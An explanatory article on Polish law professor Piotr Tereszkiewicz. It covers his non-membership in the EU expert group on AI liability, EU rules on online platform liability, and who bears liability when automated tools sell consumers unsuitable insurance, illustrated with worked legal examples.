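# Piotr Tereszkiewicz on liability for AI and digital technologies

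## Who is Piotr Tereszkiewicz, and did he sit on the EU's expert group on AI liability?

Piotr Tereszkiewicz is a professor of private law, the law governing dealings among people and businesses, at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, Poland. He works on contract, consumer and insurance law. Since 2018 he has written about whether online platforms should be liable (legally required to pay compensation) for the suppliers they bring to their customers, and about who should pay when an automated tool makes a mistake in tailoring insurance to a consumer. Over the same years the European Union was debating who should pay for harm from software and artificial intelligence (AI). An early document in that debate was the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), written by independent experts whom the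 European Commission, the EU's executive, had brought together. Tereszkiewicz was not one of its authors.

### Career and publications

According to the Jagiellonian University faculty profile, Tereszkiewicz graduated in law in Kraków in 2001 and received both a Magister Juris from Oxford and a doctorate in Kraków in 2005. The doctoral thesis, on partners' liability for the debts of a *spółka jawna* (the Polish form of general partnership), was published as a book in Polish in 2008 and in German in 2009. From 2008 to 2013 Tereszkiewicz researched comparative contract law at Heidelberg with German public funding. In 2015 Tereszkiewicz received the habilitation, a senior qualification that follows the doctorate in Poland and Germany, for a book on information duties in financial services contracts. Tereszkiewicz is also a Senior Research Affiliate at the University of Leuven in Belgium, sits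 on the board of the Polish Association of Law & Economics, and runs a "digital legal clinic" course for students in Kraków.

Tereszkiewicz has published on a broad range of subjects, even for a scholar of private law, including cross-border inheritance, court review of arbitration awards, derivatives, foreign-currency loans, a lender's liability for environmental damage and, in an animal-science journal, the dispute over ritual slaughter. The earliest publication on a digital subject in the university's selection is a 2016 chapter, written with Rafał Mańko, on digital content under British consumer law. Much of the rest concerns people who buy financial products they do not fully understand, and his later work on digital sellers grew out of that research.

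An information duty requires one party to tell the other something before they conclude a contract. In insurance, both sides have such duties. Applicants must disclose facts that bear on the risk, because insurers traditionally had few other ways to learn them. Sellers must explain the product and, increasingly, find out what the customer needs. Tereszkiewicz published a chapter on each side's duties in 2013. One compared national rules on the applicant's duty to disclose, and its title raised the question of whether the old doctrine of utmost good faith was disappearing in an age of consumer protection. The other covered the insurer's duty to advise in German and European law. It included an example that was used again in *Liability for Incorrect Client Personalization in the Distribution of Consumer Insurance* (Tereszkiewicz and Południak-Gierz, 2021), in which a travel agency's website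 offers ski trips next to a link to travel insurance that excludes winter sports. Customers could discover the exclusion by reading the terms, but many will not, because the link's placement suggests that the policy fits the trip.

In a 2020 chapter on the digitalisation of insurance contract law, Tereszkiewicz argued that a business with enough data may come to know more about its customers than they know about themselves. If so, the old reason for requiring applicants to volunteer information is much weaker, and the case for requiring sellers to give advice is stronger. In 2021, Tereszkiewicz and Południak-Gierz went further, arguing that a seller who tailors an insurance offer to a particular person is already giving advice and should be liable if the result does not suit that person.

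EU legislation had been moving in a similar direction. A 2002 directive required insurance agents and brokers to specify a customer's demands and needs. The Insurance Distribution Directive of 2016 put a comparable duty on anyone who sells insurance to customers, including insurers that sell directly. It also covered some price comparison websites.

The National Science Centre's *The Insurance Contract in the 21st Century* describes a publicly funded Polish research project in this area, with Tereszkiewicz as principal investigator. The plan was to compare Polish insurance law with the laws of eight other countries, including Germany and the United States, and with a European model law, and to study the standard terms that insurers use in practice. The stated justification was that Polish rules on the insurance contract have gaps and cannot cope with mass selling, especially as the market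 goes digital. The grant funded the 2021 article and a chapter by Południak-Gierz and Tereszkiewicz (2023), in *Digitalization's big promise and peril*, on consumers' remedies when a tool has tailored their contract badly.

Tereszkiewicz also wrote about platforms during the same period. *Digital Platforms*, a 2018 article in the *European Review of Private Law*, examined how EU law regulates platforms and when it makes them liable, and a handbook chapter on the same subject followed in 2019. Tereszkiewicz has since returned to insurance. In *Buying Insurance Online*, Infantino, Miscenic and Tereszkiewicz (2024) asked whether EU consumer law is leaving people who buy digital insurance more vulnerable instead of protecting them. The Geneva Association's *Special issue on Legal & Economic Issues of Digital Technologies in Insurance* (2025), which Tereszkiewicz edited with Christophe Courbage,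 includes an article by Tereszkiewicz and Szymon Skalski on robo-advisors, programs that recommend insurance without a human adviser. Tereszkiewicz also edited *European Insurance Law within the Digital Age* (2025) with Cristina Poncibò of the University of Turin.

The typical harm in these insurance writings is buying a policy that leaves out the risk the customer cared about, costs too much, or duplicates cover the customer already has. Much of the European debate on AI liability started instead with machines that injure people or damage their property.

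### Membership of the expert group

The Commission set up its Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in March 2018 and split it into two formations. According to the European Law Institute's *Wendehorst at the EC Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies* (2019), the Product Liability Directive Formation advised on how the existing directive on defective products applied to traditional goods and new technologies. The New Technologies Formation helped the Commission develop principles for adapting the law more widely. It met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019 and studied cases such as driverless cars, smart homes, drones and algorithmic decisions in finance, then wrote the 2019 expert report.

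The annex to that report names sixteen members, and Tereszkiewicz is not among them. The two listed for Poland are Marlena Jankowska-Augustyn and Piotr Machnikowski. The European Law Institute's *Piotr Machnikowski* independently confirms Machnikowski's membership of the Commission's group. He is a professor at the University of Wrocław, works on contract and tort law, and edited a book on European product liability in the era of new technologies.

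The annex settles the question only for the New Technologies Formation. The other formation had a different make-up. Freshfields' *Commission expert group discusses reform of the EU Product Liability Directive*, written by a lawyer who attended for the firm, describes a mix of state representatives, organisations and private experts. The annex lists two of that formation's participants, the law firm Cooley and the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, as institutional observers, but does not give its full membership.

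Tereszkiewicz has no documented role in the expert group. His Jagiellonian University profile includes a publication from 2020, so it was updated after the experts had finished. It lists grants, visiting posts and a board seat, but no Commission expert group. The author biography that the bookseller Ex Libris carries for the 2025 volume doesn't mention one either. Short biographies leave things out, so this is weaker evidence than the annex, but academics tend to mention a Commission appointment in their own field.

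The 2019 expert report therefore gives the views of its sixteen members, not Tereszkiewicz's. It also overlaps with his work less than their subjects suggest. The Commission had told the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies to confine its recommendations to liability outside contract, whereas Tereszkiewicz's insurance writings are mainly about duties between a seller and a customer. The experts acknowledged that in some digital settings contractual liability would apply alongside or instead of the rules they were examining.

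### Who pays for a faulty kettle

An example shows the difference between those kinds of liability. Suppose Anna buys an electric kettle from a shop. A week later the lid gives way as she pours, and boiling water scalds her and a guest and ruins a rug.

Anna has a contract with the shop, so she can rely on contractual liability, the duty to compensate the other party for breaking a contract or a duty owed when making it. She has to show that the kettle was not what the shop had promised and that this caused her loss. Whether carelessness matters depends on the country and the type of contract. A common compromise is presumed fault, where the law assumes that the party in breach was at fault unless that party proves otherwise. Polish insurance distributors are in this position, according to Kucharski's *Civil Law Consequences of the Non-Adjustment of an Insurance Product*. Brokers owe their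 duty under their contract with the client, and other distributors owe theirs under the statute on insurance distribution.

The second half of that definition, the duty owed when making a contract, covers what happens before anyone signs. If the shop assistant had wrongly assured Anna that the kettle was safe for a purpose she had described, many legal systems would allow a claim for the bad information itself. Tereszkiewicz's work on information duties concerns this area. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies also touched on it when discussing algorithms in financial markets. The group thought this kind of claim might be justified if AI had caused a gap in knowledge between the parties, but it expected courts to turn more often to rules on whether the contract was valid.

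The guest bought nothing, so they normally have no contract to rely on. Germany, Austria and Greece let people foreseeably close to the buyer, such as family members and guests, rely on the buyer's contract under certain conditions. Elsewhere, the guest must claim in tort.

The general rule there is fault liability, the duty to compensate for harm caused intentionally or carelessly. The guest has to prove the injury, its cause, and conduct that fell below the standard of a careful person. If Anna had noticed the loose lid and poured anyway, the guest might even have a claim against her. A claim against the manufacturer is harder because the guest would need to show what went wrong inside a factory, such as a skipped test or a known weakness in the hinge that nobody corrected. National laws sometimes ease this by reversing the burden of proof, so that the defendant has to show it took proper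 care.

Strict liability is the duty to compensate for harm without proof of fault, and legislatures usually attach it to particular sources of danger. If a delivery van runs over a pedestrian in Germany, the van's keeper is liable even if nobody drove badly. The details vary a good deal between countries. Polish law also makes keepers strictly liable, but it requires fault when vehicles collide or when the injured person was a passenger riding for free.

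The kettle falls under product liability, which makes a producer strictly liable for harm caused by a defective product. The EU introduced common rules on this in 1985, and both Anna and her guest can use them against the manufacturer, with or without a contract. They have to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between the two. A product is defective, roughly, if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a kettle whose lid comes off during pouring seems to qualify. Proof that the factory was well run does not by itself free the manufacturer from liability. The rules cover injuries and, within limits, damage to other private property such as the rug, but Anna has to go back to the shop for the price of the kettle.

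These routes can overlap. Many countries let a victim plead contract and tort in the alternative, while some require a choice between them.

In a different case, the kettle belongs to a café and fails to heat one morning. Nobody is burned and nothing else breaks, but the café loses a morning's trade. This is pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. The café cannot recover it under the 1985 product liability rules, and fault liability often limits recovery for such losses, though how much varies by country. The café's best hope is a claim under its contract with the seller.

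A consumer with the wrong insurance policy is in much the same position as the café. If a flood wrecks a house and the owner then learns that the policy excludes floods, the seller of the policy caused, at most, the lack of a payout, not the flood. That loss is purely financial, which is a large part of why Tereszkiewicz's argument about insurance depends on contracts and advice, and why a body confined to liability outside contract would not have dealt with it directly.

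### From a directive to a national claim

Most of the EU rules mentioned so far are directives. A directive requires each member state to achieve a given result by a deadline but lets it choose the legal form. The national parliament then passes or amends a statute, and private parties normally invoke that statute against each other in court, rather than the directive. An EU regulation, by contrast, applies directly. The General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, contains its own right to compensation.

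The Insurance Distribution Directive is an example of this process. The EU adopted it on 20 January 2016, and Poland implemented it through an Act of 15 December 2017. Kucharski points out in *Ewolucja odpowiedzialności za niedostosowanie umowy ubezpieczenia do wymagań i potrzeb klienta* that the Act required distributors to fit the insurance contract to the client's demands and needs, a duty no Polish statute had expressed before. The Act did not end the argument over the consequences of a breach. Paleczna and Zgonina (2026) note continuing academic interest in liability for failing to establish a customer's needs, and discuss a Polish Supreme Court judgment from before the Act came into force.

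How uniform a directive makes national laws therefore depends on what it regulates. The 1985 rules on defective products harmonise the claim for compensation itself, although the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies found that partial harmonisation has not always made outcomes as uniform as hoped. The Insurance Distribution Directive mainly regulates distributors' conduct and leaves customers' claims for damages largely to national law. Two consumers in different countries who bought the same unsuitable policy through the same website, after the same breach of duty, could have to prove different things to get their money back.

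## When should an online platform answer for what its suppliers do?

Someone who books a holiday flat online usually deals with two businesses. The host supplies the flat, and a platform operator runs the service through which host and guest make their contract. If the flat is unavailable, the guest has an obvious claim against the host. Tereszkiewicz's 2018 article, *Digital Platforms*, is about the less obvious claim against the platform operator.

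In the abstract, Tereszkiewicz argues that EU regulators and scholars came to see platform liability through the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, which dealt with providers of online services in general. He then identifies two approaches. One is to enact general provisions on platform liability, as in the academic Discussion Draft of a Directive on Online Intermediary Platforms. The other is to regulate platform businesses in detail within a single sector, as the Package Travel Directive of 2015 does for holidays. Tereszkiewicz evaluates the potential of both to inspire legislation, but the abstract does not include his verdict, and neither does the almost identical summary of the 2019 handbook chapter, *Digital Platforms*.

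After a public consultation that began in 2015, the European Commission chose to leave the E-Commerce Directive's liability rules unchanged and announced a "sectoral, problem-driven approach to regulation", according to *Standards for Duty of Care*, an article on the liability of online intermediaries.

### The hosting exemption

As Busch explains in *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*, the E-Commerce Directive only exempted online businesses, on certain conditions, from liability that other laws might impose. It did not establish when those businesses are liable. The exemption that matters most to platforms is for hosting, which means storing information, such as a supplier's listing for a flat, at a user's request.

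A court applying the exemption must first decide whether the directive covers the platform's service. The directive covers services that a business provides online, at a distance and on request. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the directive didn't cover Uber because Uber was providing transport. In 2019 it held that the directive did cover Airbnb. The court's adviser in the Airbnb case thought the most important question was whether the platform had decisive influence over the conditions on which suppliers worked, such as price and quality.

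The operator must also have stayed neutral. In cases about Google and eBay, the court said a provider loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of, or control over, what users post. The exemption also does not apply if the supplier acts under the operator's authority or control.

The exemption then depends on what the operator knows. An operator that knows of illegal activity or information and leaves it up is not protected. In a claim for damages, it can also lose protection if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. It keeps the exemption if it promptly removes or blocks the material once it finds out. It does not have to search for illegal material, because the directive bars member states from imposing a general duty to monitor users.

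Suppose Tomasz pays €900 through a platform for a week in a Lisbon flat. The host, who lets several flats as a business, has given the flat to someone else and does not return the money. Tomasz finds a hotel for €1,200. He needs his €900 back, plus the extra €300 the hotel cost, to be no worse off than if the host had honoured the booking.

The exemption is only a defence, so Tomasz first needs a ground for suing the operator. His contract for the flat is with the host, so it normally gives him no claim against the operator. He could argue that the operator was careless to list this host. In *Once again platform liability*, Filatova-Bilous (2021) thinks such claims will usually fail because an operator cannot predict which suppliers will be reliable. The exemption would probably protect the operator as well, since it had no warning about this booking. The outcome could change if the operator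 had been deleting earlier guests' complaints, which Filatova-Bilous would treat as evidence of knowledge and of an active editorial role.

Filatova-Bilous also doubts that an ordinary breach of contract is "illegal activity" within the meaning of the directive, although a fraudulent listing would be. If that is correct, an operator could know that a host regularly lets guests down and still keep the exemption. One could also draw the opposite conclusion, that a defence about stored information has no bearing on whether the operator must answer for a booking. Either way, rules about unlawful content are poorly suited to breaches of contract. Tereszkiewicz's historical point matters because the directive focuses on what the operator knew, while Tomasz's problem is who should bear the loss when a supplier fails.

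Some courts have looked instead at who the customer seemed to be dealing with. Filatova-Bilous describes a Danish passenger who bought return tickets through the booking site GoLeif.dk and was stranded when the airline went bankrupt. A Danish appeal court held the site liable because it had not made it clear enough that customers were buying from the airline. Another Danish court rejected a claim against Booking.com because the customer should have understood that it was only an intermediary. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in the 2016 case of Sabrina Wathelet, who bought a used car from a garage without realising that the garage was selling it for a private owner. The court held that the garage could count as the seller under EU sales law if it had given the consumer that impression.

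### The Discussion Draft and the package holiday

A group of academics wrote the Discussion Draft in 2015 and 2016 as a model for an EU directive. The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Online Platforms* (2019) is a revised version. Under Article 16 of the Discussion Draft, an operator that prominently presents itself as an intermediary is not liable when a supplier fails to perform. The main exception, in Article 18, makes the operator jointly liable with the supplier if the customer can reasonably rely on the operator having a "predominant influence" over the supplier.

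Facts that count towards such influence include that customers can conclude the contract only through the platform, that the operator can withhold their payments from the supplier, and that it sets the price or essentially writes the terms. Marketing also counts, particularly if the operator gives suppliers a uniform image or advertises itself instead of them. The drafters listed a promise to monitor suppliers as an optional factor. In its comments on the revised list, the European Law Institute calls the factors indicative and leaves courts to weigh them case by case.

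Suppose the host set the price, but Tomasz could book only through the site, which collected his payment, could have withheld it from the host until he arrived, wrote the cancellation terms and advertised under its own name. The operator would probably be jointly liable with the host, even if the site told Tomasz clearly that his contract was with the host. What the operator knew about the host is irrelevant. Tomasz could claim his €1,200 from the operator, which could then recover it from the host under Article 22. The draft would not have applied if the site had merely published the host's phone number. It also excluded platforms for financial services, such as insurance comparison websites.

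In *Article 16*, Fryderyk Zoll, one of the drafters, writes that a platform operator may organise both sides of a market, handle the payments and dominate the contracts between its users. In some such cases, the operator's role is close to that of a trader who does business with suppliers' help. Zoll thinks the operator and suppliers should then share the risks of those contracts as well as the profits. The suppliers remain liable because they are usually more independent than employees.

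Zoll also found a flaw in Article 16 of the draft, which protected operators that were open about being intermediaries but let each country add its own liability rules for those that were not. Customers would have faced different national rules, with a vague test of openness deciding when they applied. Zoll proposed making operators that fail the test jointly liable throughout the EU. Under a similar provision in the 2019 rules, the customer can use the same remedies against the operator as against the supplier if the operator does not prominently tell the customer, immediately before the contract is made, that the supplier is the other party. Consumers would then have consumer rights against the operator even if the supplier was a private individual, against whom they would have no such rights.

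Under the Package Travel Directive, responsibility depends on what the customer bought. A business that combines a flight and a hotel into a package is the organiser and is responsible for both, even if it calls itself an intermediary and whatever the parties declared about who was contracting with whom. Zoll points to another rule, under which a retailer that sells packages put together by an organiser outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) takes on the organiser's liability unless it shows that the organiser complies with the directive.

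If Tomasz had bought his flat and flight from the platform as a package, he would have had a claim without having to argue about predominant influence. He booked only a flat, so the directive does not apply. The sectoral approach is clearer, but it covers only customers whose purchases fall within the sector.

### The case against wider liability

An operator with thousands of hosts cannot tell which of them will fail a guest, and it seems unfair to make it pay when a host breaks a contract with a guest. Operators might also pass the cost on through higher fees, or turn away new hosts with no record, including honest ones.

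Liability under the Discussion Draft does not depend on carelessness, though the point about foresight is a good reason not to call the operator careless. An operator can estimate how many bookings will fail without knowing which ones, and it can hold back payment until the guest arrives. A guest who books one holiday a year can do neither. In ordinary cases, the operator can use its right of redress to recover the cost from the host. That right is worthless if the host is insolvent or has disappeared, so the disagreement is about who should bear that risk. Zoll's case for sharing the risk seems stronger than the objection when the operator controls the money and writes the terms, but it weakens as the operator's control shrinks.

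The objection about uncertainty is harder to answer. Article 18 has no threshold, so an operator may not know whether it is liable until a court has weighed the factors. One factor could also discourage operators from promising to check their hosts, since such a promise increases their risk of liability. The 2019 rules count only promises to go beyond what the law requires, which spares operators that do the minimum but not those that do more. The best reply is that guests choose a platform partly because of such promises, so an operator that profits from them should honour them. Some operators would probably still promise less.

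*Standards for Duty of Care* also mentions the worry that heavier duties threaten freedom of expression by making private companies judge whether content is legal. This is a serious concern for posts and videos, but it has little to do with Tomasz, who wants compensation, not the removal of a listing.

### What the EU enacted

Tereszkiewicz's article came out before the EU passed its two main laws on the subject, so matching them to his two approaches is an inference and not part of his argument.

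The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a regulation, keeps the hosting exemption largely as it was. It adds, as Busch describes, that operators do not lose the exemption merely because they search for illegal content on their own initiative.

Article 6(3) removes the exemption for some platforms that allow consumers to conclude distance contracts with traders. It applies when the platform displays an offer or arranges a sale so that an average consumer would think the platform itself, or a trader under its authority or control, is supplying the product or service. Examples in the recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, include withholding the trader's identity until after the contract is concluded and marketing the product in the platform's own name. Even then, the platform loses its protection only against liability under consumer protection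 law.

If the site clearly named Tomasz's host from the start, the operator would probably keep the exemption, although the Discussion Draft would probably have made it liable on the same facts. If the site advertised "our flats" and revealed the host's name only after payment, Article 6(3) would probably apply. Article 6(3) only removes a defence, so Tomasz would still need a consumer law rule that made the operator liable. The Wathelet judgment provides such a rule for goods, but for accommodation he would depend mainly on national law.

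Article 6(3) is closer to the general approach. It applies across sectors and, like the Discussion Draft, looks at the situation from the customer's side. The 2019 rules also treat withholding the supplier's identity until after the contract is made as a factor. The main difference is that the drafters would have given Tomasz a claim against the operator for the host's breach, but the legislature did not.

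Article 8 of the new Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, 2024) uses the same test. The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Tomasz cannot use it, because it does not cover services as such or pure economic loss. Anna, who was scalded by the faulty kettle, might be able to if she had bought the kettle on an online marketplace from a trader outside the EU.

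Anna's first claim is against the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim against the importer, the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, the business that stored and shipped the kettle. A marketplace that takes on one of these roles is liable in that role, as Retail Insight Network's *EU product liability regulations* notes. One that merely connects buyers and traders is liable only if no EU business in any of these roles can be identified and the marketplace gave the impression that Article 6(3) describes. Anna must also have asked it to identify such a business, or the distributor that supplied the kettle, and received no answer within a month.

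Hogan Lovells, a law firm, therefore links a platform's liability risk to whether it can verify and disclose who is behind a product. Marketplaces should already have some of this information. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the Digital Services Act requires them to obtain traders' names, contact details and identity documents before letting them sell, and to make reasonable efforts to check that the information is reliable. But a trader's name does not always lead to an importer in the EU.

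Filatova-Bilous had suggested a rule of this kind in 2021, drawing on a California case about a defective laptop battery. The court held Amazon strictly liable, partly because it might be the only business in the supply chain that an injured buyer could reach. Filatova-Bilous proposed that EU law make a platform liable if it was the only business the buyer could reach and it had decisive influence over how the goods were sold. Article 8 has a version of the condition about reaching the supplier, but it replaces decisive influence with the consumer's impression.

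Article 8's test comes from a general law, but on balance the article resembles the sectoral approach. It covers one kind of claim, sets out which businesses are responsible and in what order, and gives claimants someone to sue in Europe when the business mainly responsible is elsewhere. The Package Travel Directive does much the same with retailers but is stricter, because a travel retailer has to show that the foreign organiser complies with the rules, whereas a marketplace can avoid liability by giving Anna the right name in time.

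## Who should pay when an automated tool sells a consumer the wrong insurance?

The academics' draft rules on platforms left out insurance comparison websites, so someone who buys the wrong policy online has to rely on insurance law. Tereszkiewicz and Południak-Gierz argue that the customer should normally be able to claim from the insurance distributor, the business that sold the policy, whichever part of its automated system failed. They cover only ordinary consumer insurance, not policies that double as investments, which have partly different rules.

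### What the seller knows

They use "personalisation" to mean that a system tailors an offer using data about a person who stays passive. A customer who picks options from a menu is customising instead. A system can personalise before the sale by deciding who sees an offer and when, or during the sale by choosing the clauses in an individual's policy.

One of their Polish examples is the insurer ERGO Hestia, which tailors car insurance using data on driving style from Yanosik, a traffic alert app. Newer tools interact with customers directly. According to Insurance Europe's *Consumer Hub*, a Danish non-life insurer launched an AI-based personal insurance adviser in 2024.

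Tereszkiewicz and Południak-Gierz use the example of Adam, who is buying a gym pass, to show how a seller could know customers better than they know themselves. Adam will go two or three times a month but believes he will go at least twice a week. If each visit is worth €10 to him, a monthly pass is worth €20 to €30, but he would pay €80 or more. A gym that could predict his attendance could charge him for visits he will never make. A homeowner who has never seen a flood may make the opposite mistake and undervalue flood cover.

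A seller is more likely to have this advantage with driving habits than with facts that no database records. It still has to ask, for example, whether a customer is keeping a cello for a friend.

### When tailoring counts as advice

The European Union's Insurance Distribution Directive sets out the seller's main duties in its chapter "Information Requirements and Conduct of Business Rules". Article 17 requires distributors to act honestly, fairly and professionally in their customers' best interests. It also bars them from paying staff in ways that reward recommending a product when another would suit the customer better.

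Under Article 20, the distributor must specify the customer's demands and needs before the sale, based on information from the customer. It must explain the product clearly, and any contract it proposes must be consistent with those demands and needs. A distributor that gives advice must also explain why a particular product would best meet them.

Article 2(1)(15) of *Directive (EU) 2016/97 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines advice as "the provision of a personal recommendation to a customer", whether or not the customer asked for it. The definition does not require a human adviser. Tereszkiewicz and Południak-Gierz argue that a tool makes such a recommendation when it fits a product to one person's needs and situation. Customers hand over their data to get an offer that suits them, and they check the result less carefully because they trust it. The seller should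 therefore meet the standards for advice.

They would also treat consent to profiling as a request for advice. The directive's definition makes this unnecessary, but it could matter under national laws, such as those of Germany, Poland and the UK, where a request may require the seller to explore the customer's needs.

The argument is convincing for a tool that chooses someone's cover, but weaker for one that only sets a price or decides when to show an advertisement, because neither task requires a recommendation. Tereszkiewicz and Południak-Gierz distinguish a tailor-made product from one that roughly matches a profile, but many tools will offer something in between. Distributors must disclose whether they give advice, but a disclaimer should not settle whether they do, because the definition of advice depends on what they actually provide.

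Some customers don't need to argue that personalisation is advice. Selling a policy that omits a risk the customer plainly needed to cover may breach Article 20 even if nobody gave advice. The argument helps more when the policy is adequate but a better one was available.

### Four causes of failure

Suppose a distributor licenses a defective tool from a software company, and the tool ignores an important fact about the customer. Tereszkiewicz and Południak-Gierz say the distributor is liable to the customer. The distributor may then recover its loss from the software company, depending on the licence and national law. The customer bought from the distributor, so usually has a direct claim against it. A claim against the software company would be difficult, since the customer has no contract with it and product liability excludes pure economic loss. If the licence caps the software company's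 liability, the distributor bears the rest of the loss, but unlike the customer, it could negotiate the cap.

The distributor is also liable when a sound tool fails because someone configured it badly, for instance by switching off the flood option for a whole region. Tereszkiewicz and Południak-Gierz hesitate only over services that let customers design their own policies. They accept that people are generally free to make bad bargains, but few know enough about insurance to make an informed choice, so they see a strong case for regulating customised policies against severe losses, such as liability insurance. As a compromise, they would require personalised warnings and allow customisation only for customers the seller has already profiled. This would reduce privacy, because customers could no longer choose their own cover without handing over their data.

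Inadequate data can lead to a bad recommendation even when the tool and its settings are sound. Product data may be incomplete because an insurer will not share it with an outside adviser. Customer data may be too limited, out of date, or taken from an app designed for a different purpose. People also change their behaviour when they learn what companies look for. For example, purchases of carbon monoxide detectors rose after the public noticed that some insurers treated them as a sign of a trustworthy debtor.

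Tereszkiewicz and Południak-Gierz place these risks on the distributor too. They argue that applicants can fulfil their traditional duty to disclose relevant facts by consenting to profiling, provided the seller asks no further questions. Automated sales often give customers no way to add information, and a system may rank its own inferences above what customers tell it.

They make an exception for a customer whose intentional fraud leads to the wrong result. It is less clear how they would treat careless answers. Their conclusion would protect a customer who gives a wrong answer to a direct question by mistake, since that is not fraud, but their reasoning about disclosure assumes that the seller asked nothing.

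Finally, a tool can treat customers unfairly even when it works exactly as the distributor intended. The distributor may have set it to hide less profitable policies, exaggerate an unlikely risk, or charge whatever a customer mistakenly thinks the cover is worth. The case for holding the distributor liable is strongest here, but the unfairness is hard to prove. Under EU law on unfair commercial practices, the test is whether a practice would distort the decisions of an average consumer, but a personalised offer may be designed to influence one particular person. Several steps may also mislead a customer in combination even if each is harmless on its own.

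In *The Digital Vulnerability of Insurance Consumers and Personalised Pricing of Insurance Products*, Tereszkiewicz, Południak-Gierz and Walczak examine how those rules interact with data protection law when insurers personalise prices. Article 17 may offer a more direct route, since a tool that puts the seller's profit before the customer's needs is hard to reconcile with a duty to act in the customer's best interests.

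In all four situations, Tereszkiewicz and Południak-Gierz reason that the distributor chose to use the tool, while the customer cannot see how it works and is in a much weaker position. They are less clear about how strict the liability should be. They say the cause should not matter to the customer, which sounds like liability without fault, yet they base it on the general rules of contractual liability. Where the law presumes fault, a distributor could try to prove that it had carefully tested a reputable supplier's tool, and if that defence succeeded, the cause would matter to the customer.

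### An invented example: the €40,000 flood

Ewa uses an insurer's website to insure her house, which is near a river. She lets the site collect data about her and the property, and it recommends a €300 policy "tailored to your home". The policy does not cover floods, although the insurer would have added flood cover for another €120 a year. Four months later, a flood causes €40,000 of damage.

In *The nature and basis of liability for non-performance or improper performance*, Paleczna-Zgonina (2026) cites a German measure of loss that compares the customer's actual position with the position they would have been in with correct advice. Correctly advised, Ewa would have paid €120 more and received €40,000, so her damages are €40,000 − €120 = €39,880.

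The amount she receives also depends on the terms of the missing cover. If it had required her to bear the first €1,000 of any loss, she would receive €38,880. If it had paid no more than €25,000, she would receive €24,880. If no insurer would have covered the house against floods, the mistake cost her nothing, unless she can show that a warning would have led her to protect herself some other way.

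If Ewa would have refused flood cover even with perfect advice, she would have had the same uninsured loss, so her damages are zero. But it is hard to establish what she would have done. The insurer would have good evidence if the site had offered the cover, explained the risk and recorded her refusal, though in that case the insurer probably did nothing wrong.

In the 2016 judgment that Paleczna-Zgonina discusses, the Polish Supreme Court considered the case of a pilot who had turned down passenger cover, saying he flew alone, and then died in a crash that also killed his passenger. The court sent the case back because the lower court had not established which products the broker had presented to him. It also considered a comparison of their costs relevant. On that approach, a refusal protects the seller only if the customer knew what the alternatives were.

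Paleczna-Zgonina also describes a 2019 case before a German court in Brandenburg, in which a fire spread from a chimney sweep's house to neighbouring buildings. His insurer refused to pay for the neighbours' damage because he ran his business from the house. The court accepted his account that, if he had known of this exclusion, he would have rented other premises, negotiated it away or bought extra insurance. It did not reduce his damages for contributory fault, because he had clearly told the broker what risk he wanted to insure.

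Ewa could recover less if she gave the tool false data. If she lied that her house stood on a hill to get a lower premium, and the tool left out flood cover for that reason, the fraud exception would apply and she would get nothing. If she merely mistyped her postcode, Tereszkiewicz and Południak-Gierz would apparently still give her €39,880, though a court that found her 25% responsible would award €29,910. A lie about her burglar alarm should not defeat this claim, because it did not cause the missing flood cover, but it might give the insurer other rights under the policy.

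### Other remedies and national differences

Południak-Gierz and Tereszkiewicz examine other remedies in contract and consumer law, but many would not help Ewa. Polish law lets people undo a contract they made because of a serious mistake about its content, if the other party caused the mistake, knew of it or could easily have noticed it. But undoing the contract would at most return Ewa's €300 premium, and she would still have to pay for the flood damage.

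Polish law also allows a court to adjust a contract if one party exploited the other's inexperience or difficult situation to get a grossly unequal bargain. An overcharged customer might use this rule to reduce the price. Ewa's policy, however, was probably worth what she paid, and her problem was what it didn't cover. EU law gives consumers remedies for unfair commercial practices, including compensation, but Ewa would have to prove an unfair practice, not just an error.

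Ewa therefore needs damages for bad advice or an unsuitable sale, and how she can claim them depends on the country. As Paleczna-Zgonina explains, Germany's Insurance Contract Act expressly makes insurers and intermediaries liable for breaching their duties to inform and advise. The claim requires fault and covers breaches before the contract. The Polish Act on insurance distribution has no equivalent provision, and scholars disagree about whether the claim belongs in contract or tort. The law would presume the insurer's fault in a contract claim, but in tort Ewa would normally have to prove it, which is difficult if the error is inside an automated system.

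In *Ochrona klienta zawierającego umowę ubezpieczenia z perspektywy regulacji pośredników ubezpieczeniowych* (2024), Grzegorczyk, Skalski and Tereszkiewicz compare how Germany and Poland protect people who buy insurance from intermediaries online. German law requires both agents and brokers to advise customers, but in exceptional cases it allows brokers to leave some of the market out of their analysis. Polish law always requires brokers to analyse the market comprehensively, but it does not require agents to advise. They conclude that Poland better protects brokers' customers and Germany better protects agents' customers.

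German law also recognises the pseudo-broker (*Anscheinsmakler*), an intermediary that gives customers the impression of being a broker. Grzegorczyk and colleagues think this concept tends to increase customer protection. They are more critical of the position of comparison services, which arguably form a third class of intermediary in Germany and make the law less certain. Overall, they find that both systems protect customers effectively, including online.

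If Ewa had used an agent's website in Germany, she could have relied on the agent's duty to advise. In Poland, she would have had to argue that personalisation is advice, or that the policy was inconsistent with her needs. The 2021 argument is therefore most useful in countries that do not already require advice.

### Objections

Tereszkiewicz and Południak-Gierz acknowledge that the directive does not expressly require insurers to advise. Its text also counts against a general duty to do so. Article 20 includes standards for sales without advice, and Article 22 allows member states to make advice mandatory, which would be pointless if it already were. Their broader suggestion that all distributors should advise is therefore best read as a proposal for legislation. These provisions do not undermine their narrower claim that distributors advise when they personalise, because that claim rests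 on the definition of advice.

National exceptions could still weaken Ewa's case. *Annexes I VIII to the report on the application of the IDD* (2022), by EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, records a complaint about a country that let consumers waive advice. If the law allowed such waivers online, Ewa might lose her best argument by ticking a box. Citing past mis-selling, consumer associations told EIOPA that the demands-and-needs test should stay mandatory for sales without advice.

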